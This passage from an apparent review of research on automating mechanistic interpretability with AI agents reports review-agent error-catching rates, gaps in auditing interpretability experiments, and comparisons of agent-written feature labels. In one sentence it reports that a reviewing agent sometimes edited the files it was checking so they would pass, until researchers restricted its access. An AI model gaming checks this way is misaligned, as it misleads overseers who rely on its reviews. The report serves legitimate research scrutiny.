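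The reviewing agent caught 67 of the 87 problems human reviewers found, plus 51 they had missed. It also sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, acknowledges that nobody yet has good tools for checking how well the evaluators work.

Human research has much the same gap. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) points out that the field has no standard way to audit an experiment. The agent studies used weaker models than those now available, so current agents probably make fewer errors than the studies reported, but their work will still need checking. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, an agent with a full set of tools only matched Delphi's scores for feature labels, and human experts scored below both.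 The scoring method may be at fault, given how many automatic labels failed the manual check.
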